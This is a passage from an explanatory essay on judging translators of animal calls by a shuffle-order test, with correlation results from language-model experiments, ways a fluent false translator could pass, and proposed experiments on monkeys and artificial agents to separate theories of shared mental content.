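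They tried it on human languages, where they could compare the scores with real translations. They chose ten languages with little written material online, took ten Wikipedia articles in each, and had 15 language models translate the first six paragraphs of each article, one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 then judged ten random shufflings of each translation. On English originals, it had picked the correct order 96% of the time. GPT-4 separately rated the quality of each translation by comparing it with the English version of the article.

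They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages very unlike human ones, to imitate the gap between human and animal communication. The table shows the correlations between the shuffle scores and the measure of quality.

| Scores averaged for each | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54. Some of the difference is noise that averaging removes, because the English articles weren't exact translations and each score used only ten shufflings. The test is therefore more useful for ranking translators than for checking a single conversation.

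These results don't establish that the test could identify a good translator of whale communication. Translators of the invented languages received a full description of each language and its culture, which nobody has for whales. Language models also sometimes invent entire translations, but the experiments didn't include a translator designed to pass the test while getting the meaning wrong.

### A fluent false translator

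Paradise and colleagues give an example of how a bad translator could pass. If every turn began with a number, and the numbers increased, a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score. They add that anyone reading its output would soon notice the problem.

A more fluent translator could hide how little it detects. Suppose animals call more and more quietly as an exchange goes on. A program could translate loud calls as greetings, moderately loud ones as remarks about food, and quiet ones as farewells. The translated conversations would make sense only in their original order, even though the program had detected nothing except loudness.

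Another kind of false translator preserves much more of the conversation because its mistakes are consistent, like the reversed labels on Lässig's networks. Suppose one monkey asks whether the leopard is close, another replies that it has reached the river, and the first suggests that they climb. A translator that always confuses leopards with ferries and climbing with boarding would have the first monkey ask whether the ferry is close, the second reply that it has reached the river, and the first suggest that they board. Shuffling the turns would spoil both versions equally, because the turns are related in the same way in each.

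The same weakness affects an argument that Paradise and colleagues make about cost. They compare a researcher who runs n experiments on animals with one who only observes them, where each observation costs a fraction ε of what an experiment costs. Both choose from the same set of possible translators, and each translator has an error between 0 and 1. Under assumptions that favour the experiments, an observer with a quarter of the budget will, with 99% probability, find a translator whose error exceeds that of the experimenter's by at most

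√( ε(6 + 40/n) ).

If observations cost 1/2,400 as much and there are many experiments, the difference is at most about 0.05. But the result applies to whatever measure of error the researchers choose. If they use the shuffle score, the ferry translator counts as accurate, and more recordings won't expose it.

Watching the monkeys would, because they climb trees after the exchange and don't go down to the river to wait for a boat. Paradise and colleagues suggest combining the shuffle test with records of where animals are and what they are doing. Such observations are often safer for the animals than experiments. For example, sperm whales have broken off feeding dives when researchers played them killer whale calls.

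But watching the animals climb can't show whether a translator should write "leopard" or "lion", because either word would fit the climbing equally well. Researchers might have to play the alarm followed by different growls, as was done with the Diana monkeys, to find out whether the animals themselves distinguish leopards from lions.

### Separating the rival views

The four views of shared content often agree, so researchers should look for cases in which they don't. A monkey's responses to leopards and lions could provide one. Researchers would first test whether a monkey that has heard a leopard alarm reacts less to a lion's growl. They would then compare its brain activity when it sees each cat. Finally, they would try to change the activity for one cat into the activity for the other and see what the monkey does. That intervention would be very difficult in a monkey but quite feasible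 in an artificial agent trained to avoid both cats.

The table shows how many contents each view would probably assign if the animal or agent gave the same alarm for both cats.

| Further results | Interpretationist | Functional theorist | Structuralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its internal responses to the cats are the same | One | One | One |
| The responses differ, but exchanging them changes no behaviour | One | One | Two |
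| The responses differ, and exchanging them changes where it later looks for the cat | Two | Two | Two |

In the middle case, a decoder could tell the cats apart even though the system did not use the difference. A structuralist would have to explain why an unused difference counts as a difference in content, and might decide to include only relations that affect later processing. In the last case, the shared alarm call would have hidden a distinction that the animal draws for other purposes.

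To separate interpretationists from teleological theorists, researchers need a different experiment. They could reward one agent for avoiding dangerous animals and another for avoiding spotted ones, in a world where the dangerous animals are exactly the spotted ones. If the agents started out the same and learned from the same examples, they would end up identical. If both then fled from a harmless spotted cat, a teleological theorist could say that only the first had made a mistake. An interpreter who looked only at what the agents do and what is inside them would find no difference. As with the frog and the cardboard, no further test of the agents could settle who was right.

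Results could still bear on Stich's claim that sameness depends on why we are asking. Researchers could check whether many pairs of states from people, animals and models that have matching causes also have matching neighbours and effects on behaviour. If pairs that matched in one of these ways nearly always matched in the others, it would rarely matter which kind of sameness someone had in mind.
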